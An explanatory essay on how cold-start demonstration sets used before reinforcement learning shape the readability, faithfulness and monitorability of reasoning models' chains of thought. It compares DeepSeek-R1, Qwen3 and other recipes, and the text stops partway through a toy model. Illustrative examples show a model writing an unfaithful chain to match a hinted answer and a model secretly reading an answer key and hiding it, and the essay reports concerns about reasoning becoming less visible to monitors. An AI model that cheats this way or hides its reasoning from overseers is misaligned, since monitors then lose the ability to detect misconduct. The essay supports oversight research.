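# Cold-start demonstrations and the readability of reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

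## What are cold-start demonstrations, and what might they control?

Cold-start demonstrations are worked examples of reasoning that a developer uses to fine-tune a language model just before training it by reinforcement learning. Each example pairs a question with a written solution that gives the steps and then the answer. The full set, called a seed set, typically holds between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of examples, a tiny amount of text compared with what the model learned language from. In the long reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded mostly for correct answers, regardless of what the reasoning looks like.

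The readability of a model's written reasoning matters because developers and safety researchers, often with the help of other AI models, search it for signs of error or misconduct. If a seed set permanently fixed the language and style of that reasoning, developers could keep it readable with little effort. If the seed set's effects wear off during reinforcement learning, they need another method.

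### One problem through three stages of training

A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives 15 pens away. How many pens does it have left? The answer is 69.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the pen problem, it may continue with "69" or just as easily with a second exercise about pencils, because one question often follows another on a school worksheet. If the prompt asks for step-by-step working, the model will often write something like "7 × 12 = 84, 84 − 15 = 69". The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought.

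Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which the model learns to reproduce given example texts. For the pen problem the developer might supply this demonstration: "Let me first find the total. 7 × 12 = 84. Then 15 pens leave, so 84 − 15 = 69. The answer is 69." Training changes the model's parameters so that this text becomes a more probable continuation of the question. It does so by lowering a loss, the negative log-probability of the demonstration's tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one):

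L = −[log p(w₁ | x) + log p(w₂ | x, w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the question and w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the demonstration, including both the reasoning and the answer. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) maximise the same objective with the sign reversed.

Fine-tuning teaches the style of the demonstrations as well as their method, and the training signal is strongest where their phrasing departs from the model's habits. Suppose the model already gives "84" a probability of 0.9 after "7 × 12 =", but gives the opening word "Let" a probability of only 0.05 because it usually begins with a number. "84" then adds about 0.11 to the loss, while "Let" adds about 3.0, nearly thirty times as much, though it does nothing for the arithmetic. This happens because the loss treats all output tokens equally, whatever their function, as Kmainasi, Kutlu and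 colleagues (2026) note in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*. Developers can exclude chosen tokens from the loss. The recipe in *InftyThink+* (2026), for a model that reasons in rounds and summarises between them, excludes the earlier summaries and so trains only on the new text.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no demonstration. The model writes its own attempts at the question, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. One such attempt, chain of thought and answer together, is a rollout. In the simplest version, which Pang and colleagues use for mathematics, the reward is:

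R = 1 if the final answer is correct, and R = 0 otherwise

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others for the same question. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes 16 rollouts for the pen problem and 4 of them end in 69. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, with a cap that keeps each update small.

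The reward therefore depends only on the answer, even though the update affects every word of the reasoning. A correct rollout in English and a correct rollout that switches between English and Spanish both get an advantage of 1.73. If the mixed-language rollouts happened to end in 69 slightly more often, training would make mixing more common, and the reward would not penalize it. When all 16 rollouts are correct, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, so Pang and colleagues filter such groups out.

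Working systems often add other terms to this bare reward. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company's account of its first widely used reasoning models, describes an equally weighted format reward for placing the reasoning between two tags. This reward governs where the reasoning appears in the output but not how it is worded. Kmainasi and colleagues, who train models to classify hateful memes, also reward a minimum length of reasoning. Without that term, the model learned to write very short or empty chains of thought and still received most of the reward. Many developers also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, though Pang and colleagues drop it to encourage exploration.

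### The two meanings of "cold start"

A model can learn to reason without any seed set. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with a few thousand examples that it called cold-start data.

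The term "cold start" seems to have first named a problem and later its remedy. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) uses it for the unstable early phase of reinforcement learning, which the demonstrations are supposed to stabilize. DeepSeek uses it for the demonstrations themselves.

Other authors use "cold start" for the opposite case. Kmainasi and colleagues use it to mean reinforcement learning that begins directly from an existing model, with no fine-tuning on the task beforehand, and they call such fine-tuning a "warm-up". *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), on training AI agents from written critiques, calls the same stage a "warm start". *Pangu Embedded* (2025) uses both terms, describing fine-tuning on a "seed dataset" as a warm-up phase that produces the cold-start point for reinforcement learning. A "cold-start model" may therefore have been trained on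 thousands of demonstrations or on none, and readers can tell which only from the training recipe.

### Style, legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

A seed set might influence several properties of a chain of thought, and improving one does not necessarily improve the others.

Style is how the reasoning is written. For example, "Total: 84. Remaining: 69." and "Hmm, 12 in a box, 7 boxes, so 84. Wait, 15 are gone. 69, then" differ in style, but any reader can follow both.

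Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the chain of thought. For example, "Total 84 ja, minus fifteen vantage vantage, 69 stands" is hard to follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score legibility from 0 to 4. A chain scores 4 if it is easy to follow and entirely in the language of the prompt, and 0 if it is gibberish or in another language. Muddled or mistaken reasoning can still earn a 4 if a reader can follow it. A separate score, coverage, measures whether the chain contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer. A complete solution in a language other than the prompt's can therefore score 0 on legibility and 4 on coverage.

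Faithfulness is how well the chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Suppose the prompt for the pen problem adds that a teacher believes the answer is 71, and the model writes: "7 × 12 = 84. Two of the 15 pens came back, so 84 − 13 = 71." The chain is perfectly legible, and its English and arithmetic are correct. But no pens came back, and the chain is unfaithful because the teacher's remark produced the 71.

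Monitorability is how reliably a monitor, which may be a person or another model, can infer a property of the model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Suppose the model has access to a folder of files and writes: "caja 12x7 ?? skip skip. open key.txt → 69. put 69 no show." A reader may not understand half of this, but a monitor looking for cheating needs only the mention of the answer key. The same chain doesn't help a monitor find out whether the model can multiply, so monitorability depends on both the monitor and the question it is trying to answer.

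Faithfulness concerns the link between the reasoning text and the computation inside the model. Emmons and colleagues hold that nobody can yet measure it directly, because nobody can fully interpret that computation as reasoning. Monitorability, however, can be tested by experiment. In one kind of test, researchers change something in the model's input, check whether its behaviour changes in response, and then check whether a monitor can detect the corresponding change in the reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies this test to an experimental model.

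In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give evidence that one of the two can exist without the other in practice. They first had models look for security flaws in computer code. In one model they suppressed an internal direction associated with the step of identifying a flaw. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which suggests that the step in the text had some counterpart in the computation. Yet a jury of language models, given the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, matched the human labels only 42% of the time. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 53%. In one case the jury accepted a fluent explanation of a memory error that could not occur.

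Their second experiment inserted hints from supposed authorities into factual questions. A monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven different analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The samples are small, and the causal effect in the first experiment is borderline. The monitor's success in the second can't be shown to depend on the reasoning, since a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. Still, the results don't support inferring one property from the other. That inference is tempting with seed sets because legibility is the property a developer can most easily see in the examples.

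### Why overseers care

Developers now typically use one AI model to monitor another. These monitors review both the model's actions and its reasoning text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

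*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, several universities and other bodies, makes the standard case for monitoring a model's chain of thought. It gives two reasons why the chain of thought might reveal what a model is doing. The first is necessity. In a Transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading models, the computation for a single token passes through a fixed number of layers, and a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down as text. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to.

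When a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a task, the text must contain the information it needs, but people may not be able to read it, since a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to write in ordinary language because their original training made that a strong habit. Further training can change the habit. Earlier training relied almost entirely on text that people had written or judged. Training on outcomes doesn't keep a model's writing close to such text, and the paper warns that chains of thought may drift from legible English as developers scale up this kind of training.

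Korbak and colleagues also see a danger in the obvious fix, which is to reward readable reasoning directly. Under a pure outcome reward, reasoning is useful only for reaching a correct answer, so a model gains nothing by making it look innocent. Rewarding pleasing reasoning removes that protection and may make the text a less faithful record. Cold-start demonstrations seem to offer a middle course because they shape the wording only during fine-tuning, though it is unclear whether that brief pressure is enough.

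The paper also asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. Those requests have become a point of dispute. In September 2026, safety researchers argued that OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text, and *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the request for such disclosures. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening in the AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, some faster than the researchers had expected.

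### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim about seed sets is that they decide where reinforcement learning starts. This is nearly true by construction, because the first rollouts come from the fine-tuned model and the reward can only select among outputs the model writes. If every demonstration opens with "Let me first find the total", most early rollouts on the pen problem will open that way too.

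The strong claim is that the language, structure and faithfulness of the finished model's reasoning still depend on which cold-start demonstrations the developer chose, even after thousands of reinforcement learning updates. This could be true of some of these properties but not others.

A direct test would start with two models that differ only in their seed sets, give both the same reinforcement learning, and compare what they write afterward. Released models seldom allow this comparison. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, was also rewarded for keeping its reasoning in one language, and it was fine-tuned a second time, on much more data, after its first round of reinforcement learning. If its reasoning is readable, the seed set is one of at least three possible causes.

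Some experiments vary the starting point and keep the later training fixed, but they measure accuracy. Pang and colleagues put the small model Qwen3-4B through the same mixed-subject reinforcement learning with and without 10,000 demonstrations beforehand. It averaged 57.7 across their benchmarks with the demonstrations and 55.1 without them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 47.0 and 41.9. *Beyond Corrected Actions* compared models after 300 steps of identical reinforcement learning. A model that had first imitated an expert's solutions earned a higher training reward than an unprepared model, but did no better on held-out tasks. A model that had first trained on critiques did keep a lead on those tasks, and needed only about 60 steps to match the unprepared model's best held-out result. The starting point can therefore affect accuracy even after at least a short run of reinforcement learning,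 depending on what the examples taught. These scores are only indirect evidence about readability, because a correct answer earns its reward in any wording, so the wording could drift while accuracy stayed the same.

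## What do developers put in the seed set?

Most developers of reasoning models describe their seed sets in a paragraph or two. DeepSeek-AI has described DeepSeek-R1's much more fully, mainly in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of its report. Such a description shows which properties the developer meant to teach and how many stages came between the seed set and the released model, though it can't by itself show whether the seed set's effects persist.

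### The recipe for DeepSeek-R1's seed set

DeepSeek took the solutions from R1-Zero, its model trained without demonstrations, and had people and a second model repair the prose.

DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning questions and sampled several chains of thought for each from R1-Zero, at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1.0, the model picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token, so repeated attempts at a question differ. DeepSeek kept only the attempts that reached the correct answer in a readable format. A program compared mathematics answers with the reference answers, and simple rules removed chains that repeated themselves or mixed languages.

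Human annotators then rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek put their rewrites in a prompt as examples, and a language model rewrote more chains the same way. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, polished the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question. R1-Zero had ended its attempts with a bare answer, so DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short worked solution to follow each chain. DeepSeek instructed it not to add any steps that weren't in the reasoning. Finally, people checked the rewritten examples.

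Suppose R1-Zero had solved the pen problem by writing "We have 7 × 12 = 84, 然后 84 − 15 = 69", where the Chinese word means "then". After editing, the demonstration might read: "I need to find how many pens are left. 7 boxes of 12 pens make 84. The school gives away 15, so 69 remain." The editors kept R1-Zero's arithmetic but added the opening sentence, changed "we" to "I" and replaced the Chinese with English. Fine-tuning has the most effect on wording the model would not have chosen, so much of the training signal comes from the editors' changes.

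For sums as simple as 1 + 1, the demonstrations began with DeepSeek-V3 instead of R1-Zero. It imitated short examples, which kept its reasoning to a sentence or two. The programming problems came from two competition sites, 5,151 from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. These sites don't publish their tests, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to remove faulty tests, and kept the tests that exposed incorrect submissions.

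DeepSeek gives the size of the seed set only as "thousands" and doesn't give the share from each source. It lists filtering and translation as remedies for mixed languages, but doesn't explain which chains it discarded and which it translated.

### Why DeepSeek wanted a conversational style

DeepSeek's stated reasons for using a seed set changed between versions of its report. In the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, the company said it wanted to avoid an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning and make the reasoning readable. It also reported better performance than R1-Zero's from a format designed with human priors, meaning people's assumptions about what good reasoning looks like.

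In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek calls its motive for creating the seed set primarily "product-driven". It says users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning reads like a person's own thoughts. The annotators therefore favoured first-person chains that begin by making sense of the problem, then reason in detail, with reflection and checking. DeepSeek does not list oversight as a reason, though some of the same qualities also help a monitor.

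R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while the finished R1 writes "I" more often, a feature it shares with the seed set. DeepSeek gives no counts, and the similarity is weak evidence that the feature persisted from the seed set, because later training data taught a conversational style again.

DeepSeek gives an unusual warning that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. The company attributes the vivid reasoning mainly to heuristics its engineers built in, and denies that the reasoning shows human-like intelligence. A phrase such as "let me double-check" may therefore introduce a real check, or it may just be wording the model learned from the demonstrations.

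Some of the human-sounding vocabulary appeared before the editing, however. DeepSeek counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", in R1-Zero's output during training. Their frequency rose five- to sevenfold without any demonstrations, and "wait" became common only after about step 8,000 of 10,400. The seed set therefore selected and reworded reflection that reinforcement learning had already produced.

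DeepSeek also concedes that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have had potential beyond the limits of current human priors. The rewriting may therefore have discarded something useful because no person would have written it that way. The first version had presented human priors as an advantage, and readers can compare the two views using the company's later figures.

### What the seed set cost in accuracy

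The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives benchmark scores for three intermediate models as well as R1-Zero and R1. Dev1 is the base model after fine-tuning on the seed set, and Dev2 is Dev1 after a round of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Dev3 comes from a second, much larger round of fine-tuning. A final round of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into R1.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
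|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (American competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
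| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1 scores 18.9 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 30.1 points below it on CNMO. DeepSeek attributes this loss in reasoning to the seed set's small size. But Dev1 follows format instructions far better than R1-Zero and writes somewhat better programs. The first round of reinforcement learning then recovered 15 points on AIME and nearly 16 on CNMO.

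Describing the gap between R1-Zero and Dev1 as a loss can be misleading, because R1-Zero had gone through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning and Dev1 had gone through none. A fairer baseline is the base model from which both descend, which scored 15.6 on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training. A few thousand edited demonstrations raised the base model's score about 70% of the way to R1-Zero's.

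R1 still finished below R1-Zero on two of these benchmarks, by 4.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 9.3 points on CNMO. Human-style reasoning may have held it back, but other differences in training could each account for a few points. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which it found slightly reduced performance, and trained it on general requests as well as reasoning. R1's training used about 41,000 GPU hours, against 101,000 for R1-Zero.

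The evidence that human priors helped is also weaker than it first appeared. In the January 2025 version, R1-Zero scored 71.0 on AIME, 8.8 points behind R1. The revised score of 77.9 reduces R1's lead to 1.9 points. These scores don't show a large benefit from human priors or prove a loss. The comparison measures only accuracy, with no score for legibility or language mixing, so it can't show how readable the reasoning was at each stage.

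### The second fine-tuning

The seed set's influence is hard to trace mainly because of a step DeepSeek took after the first round of reinforcement learning. It used Dev2 to write a new set of examples, then fine-tuned the original base model on them instead of continuing to train Dev2.

The new set held 804,745 examples, on the order of a hundred times as many as the seed set. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning examples from Dev2. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and came largely from the data and methods used for DeepSeek-V3. Mathematics was the largest category, with 395,285 examples, followed by code with 211,129. Examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

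To make the reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled several answers per question and kept the correct ones. Where simple rules couldn't determine whether an answer was correct, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the reference answer. DeepSeek also removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code because, according to the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read".

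Dev2 was trained on demonstrations that people and DeepSeek-V3 had edited for readability, and its reinforcement learning included a reward for consistent language. DeepSeek reports that some of its reasoning was still hard to read, but doesn't give the proportion, and there was no version of Dev2 without the seed set to compare it with. Still, the seed set did not guarantee readable reasoning after even one round of reinforcement learning.

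The fresh start also means that R1 keeps none of the parameter changes made by the seed set, which influenced it through text instead. Suppose the seed set had taught Dev1 the phrase "Let me first find the total". Dev2 would have kept the phrase only if reinforcement learning had not removed it. The phrase would then have had to appear in correct answers that passed the readability filter before the base model could learn it from them. A habit lost at any of these steps could not reach R1 by this route, though the base model might already have had it or might have learned it from the other 200,000 examples.

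A model can evidently learn a great deal from another model's written answers. Dev3 was trained on Dev2's answers and had no reinforcement learning of its own, yet it scored 78.1 on AIME, compared with 74.0 for Dev2. The improvement is probably partly due to keeping only Dev2's correct answers for training.

The first version of DeepSeek's report describes retraining the base model in the second fine-tuning, and the *Nature* supplement names DeepSeek-V3-Base as the starting point for both rounds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, instead presents the second round as a continuation from the model that had just finished reinforcement learning. If the survey is right, the seed set's effect on the parameters could have lasted through to R1.

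DeepSeek also used the second set to teach style directly, repeating many of the seed set's lessons on a far larger scale. For some tasks outside mathematics and code, it asked a model to write a chain of thought in short paragraphs, in a natural conversational tone and without technical formatting. The chain had to begin with the user's situation and needs, including unstated ones. Human annotators checked the results.

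The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, or about 870,000 rollouts if each step still used 512, as in the first round. R1's readable reasoning is therefore mainly evidence about how well the effect of 800,000 filtered examples lasts through 1,700 steps with a language reward in place throughout. It is much weaker evidence about how well the effect of a few thousand demonstrations would have lasted alone.

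DeepSeek trained its smaller "distilled" models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the same 800,000 examples and released them without any reinforcement learning. Researchers often use these models as starting points for their own reinforcement learning, so their experiments begin with a style learned from far more examples than a typical seed set contains.

### Small sets in other models

DeepSeek blamed Dev1's weaker reasoning on too few demonstrations. By contrast, Alibaba's Qwen team preferred to keep both the examples and the training steps to a minimum, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The team wanted the seed set to teach basic patterns of reasoning without pushing for high scores straight away, so that reinforcement learning would have room to improve on those patterns.

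The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A small seed set may weaken a model's reasoning at first, as it did for Dev1, and reinforcement learning may then make up most of the loss. But the Qwen team's preference for a light first stage is awkward for anyone who wants the seed set to set the style of reasoning permanently. That stage is meant to leave later training free to change the model, and nothing in the design limits the changes to method, so the wording can change too.

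The Qwen team built its small seed set from problems in mathematics, code, logic and science that had a verified answer or a set of tests. The team used a language model to remove questions that were hard to check and those the model could answer correctly without written reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from the same team, then wrote several responses to each remaining question. When QwQ-32B kept failing on a question, human annotators assessed its answers.

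For questions with at least one correct response, the team discarded any response that had one of six faults:

- a wrong final answer;
- substantial repetition;
- obvious guessing without adequate reasoning;
- a mismatch between the reasoning and the final summary;
- inappropriate mixing of languages or shifts in style;
- a suspicious similarity to questions the team had held back for testing.

Two of these rules target repetition and changes of language or style, which directly affect readability. The rule about mismatched summaries is more closely related to faithfulness. Because it only compares two pieces of text, it can't detect a chain of thought that agrees with its summary but misrepresents how the model reached the answer.

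After reinforcement learning, the Qwen team kept training the same model, whereas R1's training restarted from the base model and so discarded the seed set's effect on the parameters. Qwen3's next fine-tuning, like R1's, used reasoning that the trained model had written itself, in this case in answer to the questions from the seed stage. The seed set could therefore influence the final Qwen3 model through both the parameters and the fine-tuning text.

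Reinforcement learning on reasoning was also short. The team used 3,995 questions, none of them from the seed set, and the largest model's AIME score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. Each step used a large batch with many rollouts per question, so the step counts aren't directly comparable with DeepSeek's. Even so, a style that lasted through those 170 steps would have been tested less than one that lasted through thousands. The small Qwen3 models mostly skipped this sequence and learned from the outputs of larger ones, using about a tenth of the compute.

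Other developers also prefer small sets but reveal less about them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used carefully designed prompts to make a small warm-up set of verified reasoning examples for *Kimi k1.5* (2025), but doesn't say how many it made. The examples were meant to show planning, evaluation of intermediate steps, reflection and the exploration of alternatives. Moonshot describes the structure of the reasoning more than its language or tone, both of which DeepSeek cared a good deal about.

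*Pangu Embedded* describes a set of tens of thousands of examples that developers at Huawei built with several cooperating AI models and refined with human help. They deliberately varied both the patterns of reasoning and the linguistic style, whereas DeepSeek's editors steered every chain towards one conversational voice. Variety might give reinforcement learning more styles to choose from, including some that are hard to read. A uniform style might be easier to keep, or easier to lose all at once. Testing these possibilities would require two training runs that differed only in this respect.

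In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax describes a seed set of long reasoning examples meant to teach reflection, with mathematics and code making up about 60% of the set. MiniMax does not report how many examples it used, which model or people wrote them, or how it selected them. It does report that the mathematics questions for reinforcement learning could not overlap with those for fine-tuning, because leaked questions discourage exploration. Before fine-tuning, MiniMax had trained the model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, with science, code, books and reasoning making up 70% of the mixture. Some of the model's reasoning habits may come from that earlier training, which makes it harder to attribute them to the seed set.

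### When the training pipeline replaces its own seed set

Zhipu AI describes a pipeline similar to DeepSeek's in *GLM-4.5* (2025). It first trained three specialist models, one each for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, on a "small set" of long reasoning examples, and then trained each by reinforcement learning. Zhipu does not state the size or source of that set. The specialists then wrote millions of examples, which Zhipu used to train the base model. As with R1, the seed set could influence the released model only through text written by models trained on it.

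Zhipu's filters for the large set removed answers that were repetitive, truncated, too short or badly formatted. When the company also dropped the half of the questions with the shortest responses, scores in mathematics and science rose by 2% to 4%. A filter of this kind improves accuracy but also teaches the model to write at length, whether or not the developer cares about length.

For agent tasks, Zhipu repeats a cycle in which it trains the model by reinforcement learning until progress slows, replaces the original demonstrations with the trained model's own responses, and fine-tunes again. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), on the company's models for images and text, describes a similar practice of adding good samples from reinforcement learning back into the seed set. That set is mostly in Chinese and English, with a small share of other languages, and follows a standard layout.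 With either practice, the seed set changes over successive cycles. If the reasoning becomes slightly harder to read in one round, samples of it can enter the next seed set and train the model to write that way, unless a filter removes them.

Zhipu also reports an experiment with more direct evidence on whether habits learned in fine-tuning persist. Fine-tuning had accustomed a smaller test model to responses of up to 64,000 tokens. When reinforcement learning began with a lower limit and raised it in stages, the model's responses grew shorter and its accuracy fell. A final stage at the full limit did not undo this. Starting reinforcement learning at 64,000 tokens worked better. Although the experiment varied the reinforcement learning rather than the seed set, and concerned length rather than clarity, it suggests that later training can permanently remove a habit learned from demonstrations.

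Neither the original demonstrations nor the later filters eliminated language mixing in GLM-4.5. Towards the end of training, Zhipu still had to correct it, along with excessive repetition and formatting mistakes. These faults often appeared in less than 1% of outputs, too rarely for ordinary reinforcement learning to remove them efficiently, so Zhipu collected questions that tended to trigger them.

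### Borrowed reasoning and very large sets

Developers can also take their demonstrations from someone else's model. NVIDIA reports in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) that fine-tuning on synthetic data from a strong reasoning model is very effective for adding reasoning to smaller ones, but NVIDIA needed large-scale reinforcement learning to go beyond what the teacher could do. In *K2-Think* (2025), the developers fine-tuned their base model on an existing dataset, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, to teach the model to set out its reasoning clearly before answering.

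The non-profit Allen Institute for AI used far more data for the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025). Five of its sources alone supply more than a million prompts, some of them repeated with different answers. The institute took many questions from earlier open projects, filtered them and had models write the reasoning. It used QwQ-32B, which also wrote Qwen3's demonstrations, for incomplete reasoning chains from one of those projects, and doubled the length limit to 32,000 tokens. It also removed responses in which the model gave itself a name other than Olmo.

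A million examples is more than the term "seed set" usually suggests. The model also goes through preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, between training on these examples and reinforcement learning. If the finished model writes clearly after a million demonstrations, this is poor evidence that 5,000 would have had the same effect.

Shared teachers also complicate comparisons between models. Qwen3 and Olmo 3 both learned partly from QwQ-32B, so a phrase they share may come from that model. An observer who saw it in both after reinforcement learning might conclude that this kind of training naturally produces it, even if both had learned it beforehand.

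In more recent reports, seed sets serve narrower purposes. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SK Telecom, describes a seed set that deliberately includes reasoning in Korean. The company prepared the Korean examples itself, because good ones were scarce, and combined them with open English material on mathematics, code, science and tool use. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on models that handle images and video, describes the same two rounds of filtering as Qwen3, first of questions and then of responses. The material includes whole textbooks and two-hour videos.

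*When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), a November paper on training agents, describes a seed set used to teach the older Qwen3-8B the formats for calling tools. The researchers had the large model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attempt 500 software tasks and 500 web research tasks, and kept the attempts that passed an automatic check. After training on these, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 8.6% to 11.2% on a software benchmark and from 12.7% to 16.4% on a research benchmark. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, skipped this step and went straight into the next stage. Both models had already learned to reason before the experiment began, so any lasting influence on the style of their reasoning would have to come from earlier training done by other people.

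The main recipes compare as follows:

| Report | Number of examples | Who wrote the reasoning | Selection and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | "Thousands" | Mostly R1-Zero; people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote it | Correct answer, no repetition, one language, human check |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | No figure; small by design | QwQ-32B | Filters for questions, then six tests for responses |
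| *Kimi k1.5* | No figure; "small" | A model following designed prompts | Verified reasoning |
| *Pangu Embedded* | Tens of thousands | Several cooperating models | Quality checks and human refinement |
| *GLM-4.5* | No figure; "small" | No source given | No filters given for the first set |
| *MiniMax-M1* | No figure | No source given | About 60% mathematics and code; no filters given |
| *Llama-Nemotron* | NVIDIA has released the data | A strong reasoning model | High-quality synthetic data |
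| *Olmo 3* | Over a million prompts in five sources alone | Models, including QwQ-32B | Filtered questions; no foreign model names |
| *When Every Rollout Fails* | Successful attempts at 1,000 tasks | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Automatic check of each attempt |

### What the filters select for

The most common test in these recipes is whether the final answer is correct, which is a weak test of reasoning. A chain of thought can reach 69 on the pen problem through a lucky guess or two errors that cancel out, and it will still pass. Extra filters for repetition, format and language make the remaining text easier to read, but they don't show that the text led to the answer.

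Some filters could reduce faithfulness. For example, QwQ-32B might be unable to solve a multiple-choice question and write "I can't work this out, so I'll pick B" in one response, but give a confident, baseless argument for B in another. If B is correct, the Qwen team's rule against obvious guessing removes the first response but may keep the second. A model trained on the remaining responses sees fewer examples of admitting to a guess.

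The rule should still remove many actual guesses, and a model that has mostly seen full arguments may guess less often. Which effect is larger depends on how many hollow arguments pass the filter, and the Qwen team doesn't report how many responses each rule removed. The published recipes are much more specific about filtering for readable text than about filtering for honest text, which is a separate task.

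DeepSeek's rewriting raises a related difficulty, because the demonstrations used to train R1's base model were paraphrases of the reasoning that had led to the answers. R1-Zero wrote a messier chain of thought before each answer, and annotators and DeepSeek-V3 polished it afterwards. DeepSeek prints in full its strict instructions against adding new steps, but these applied to the short solution at the end. For the chain of thought, DeepSeek quotes only the instruction to translate, and otherwise describes the aim as proper formatting and "human-friendly expression". A careful paraphrase would preserve the method, but readers can't judge how careful the rewriting was without seeing the chains from before and after it.

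To test whether the demonstrations' effect on readability lasts through reinforcement learning, a researcher would need the demonstrations, the model just after fine-tuning on them, and the same measure of readability before and after reinforcement learning. NVIDIA has released the demonstrations for one family of models. DeepSeek and the Qwen team both report accuracy at the start and end of a round of reinforcement learning, but not readability.

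## Why could a few thousand examples outlast reinforcement learning?

A seed set is tiny next to the training that follows it. R1's final stage alone took an estimated 870,000 rollouts. But reinforcement learning can only reward text that the model already writes, so a small set could have a lasting effect by making other ways of writing rare. A toy model with just two styles of reasoning shows when this would and wouldn't happen. Only training runs that vary the seed set can test whether its influence actually lasts, and the next section covers those.

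### A model with two styles

Suppose every demonstration in the seed set is written in plain English sentences (style A). After fine-tuning, the model writes in style A with probability q and otherwise in a clipped mixture of words and symbols (style B). Rollouts in style A reach the correct answer at rate a, and those in style B at rate b.

The value of q depends on the mix of styles in the seed set. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) proves, in a simplified model, that enough fine-tuning brings a model's mix of reasoning patterns arbitrarily close to the mix in its training examples. A few thousand examples in a single style could therefore push q very close to 1. A deliberately varied set, like Huawei's for Pangu Embedded, would leave q lower.

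The model's expected reward is:

J = qa + (1 − q)b

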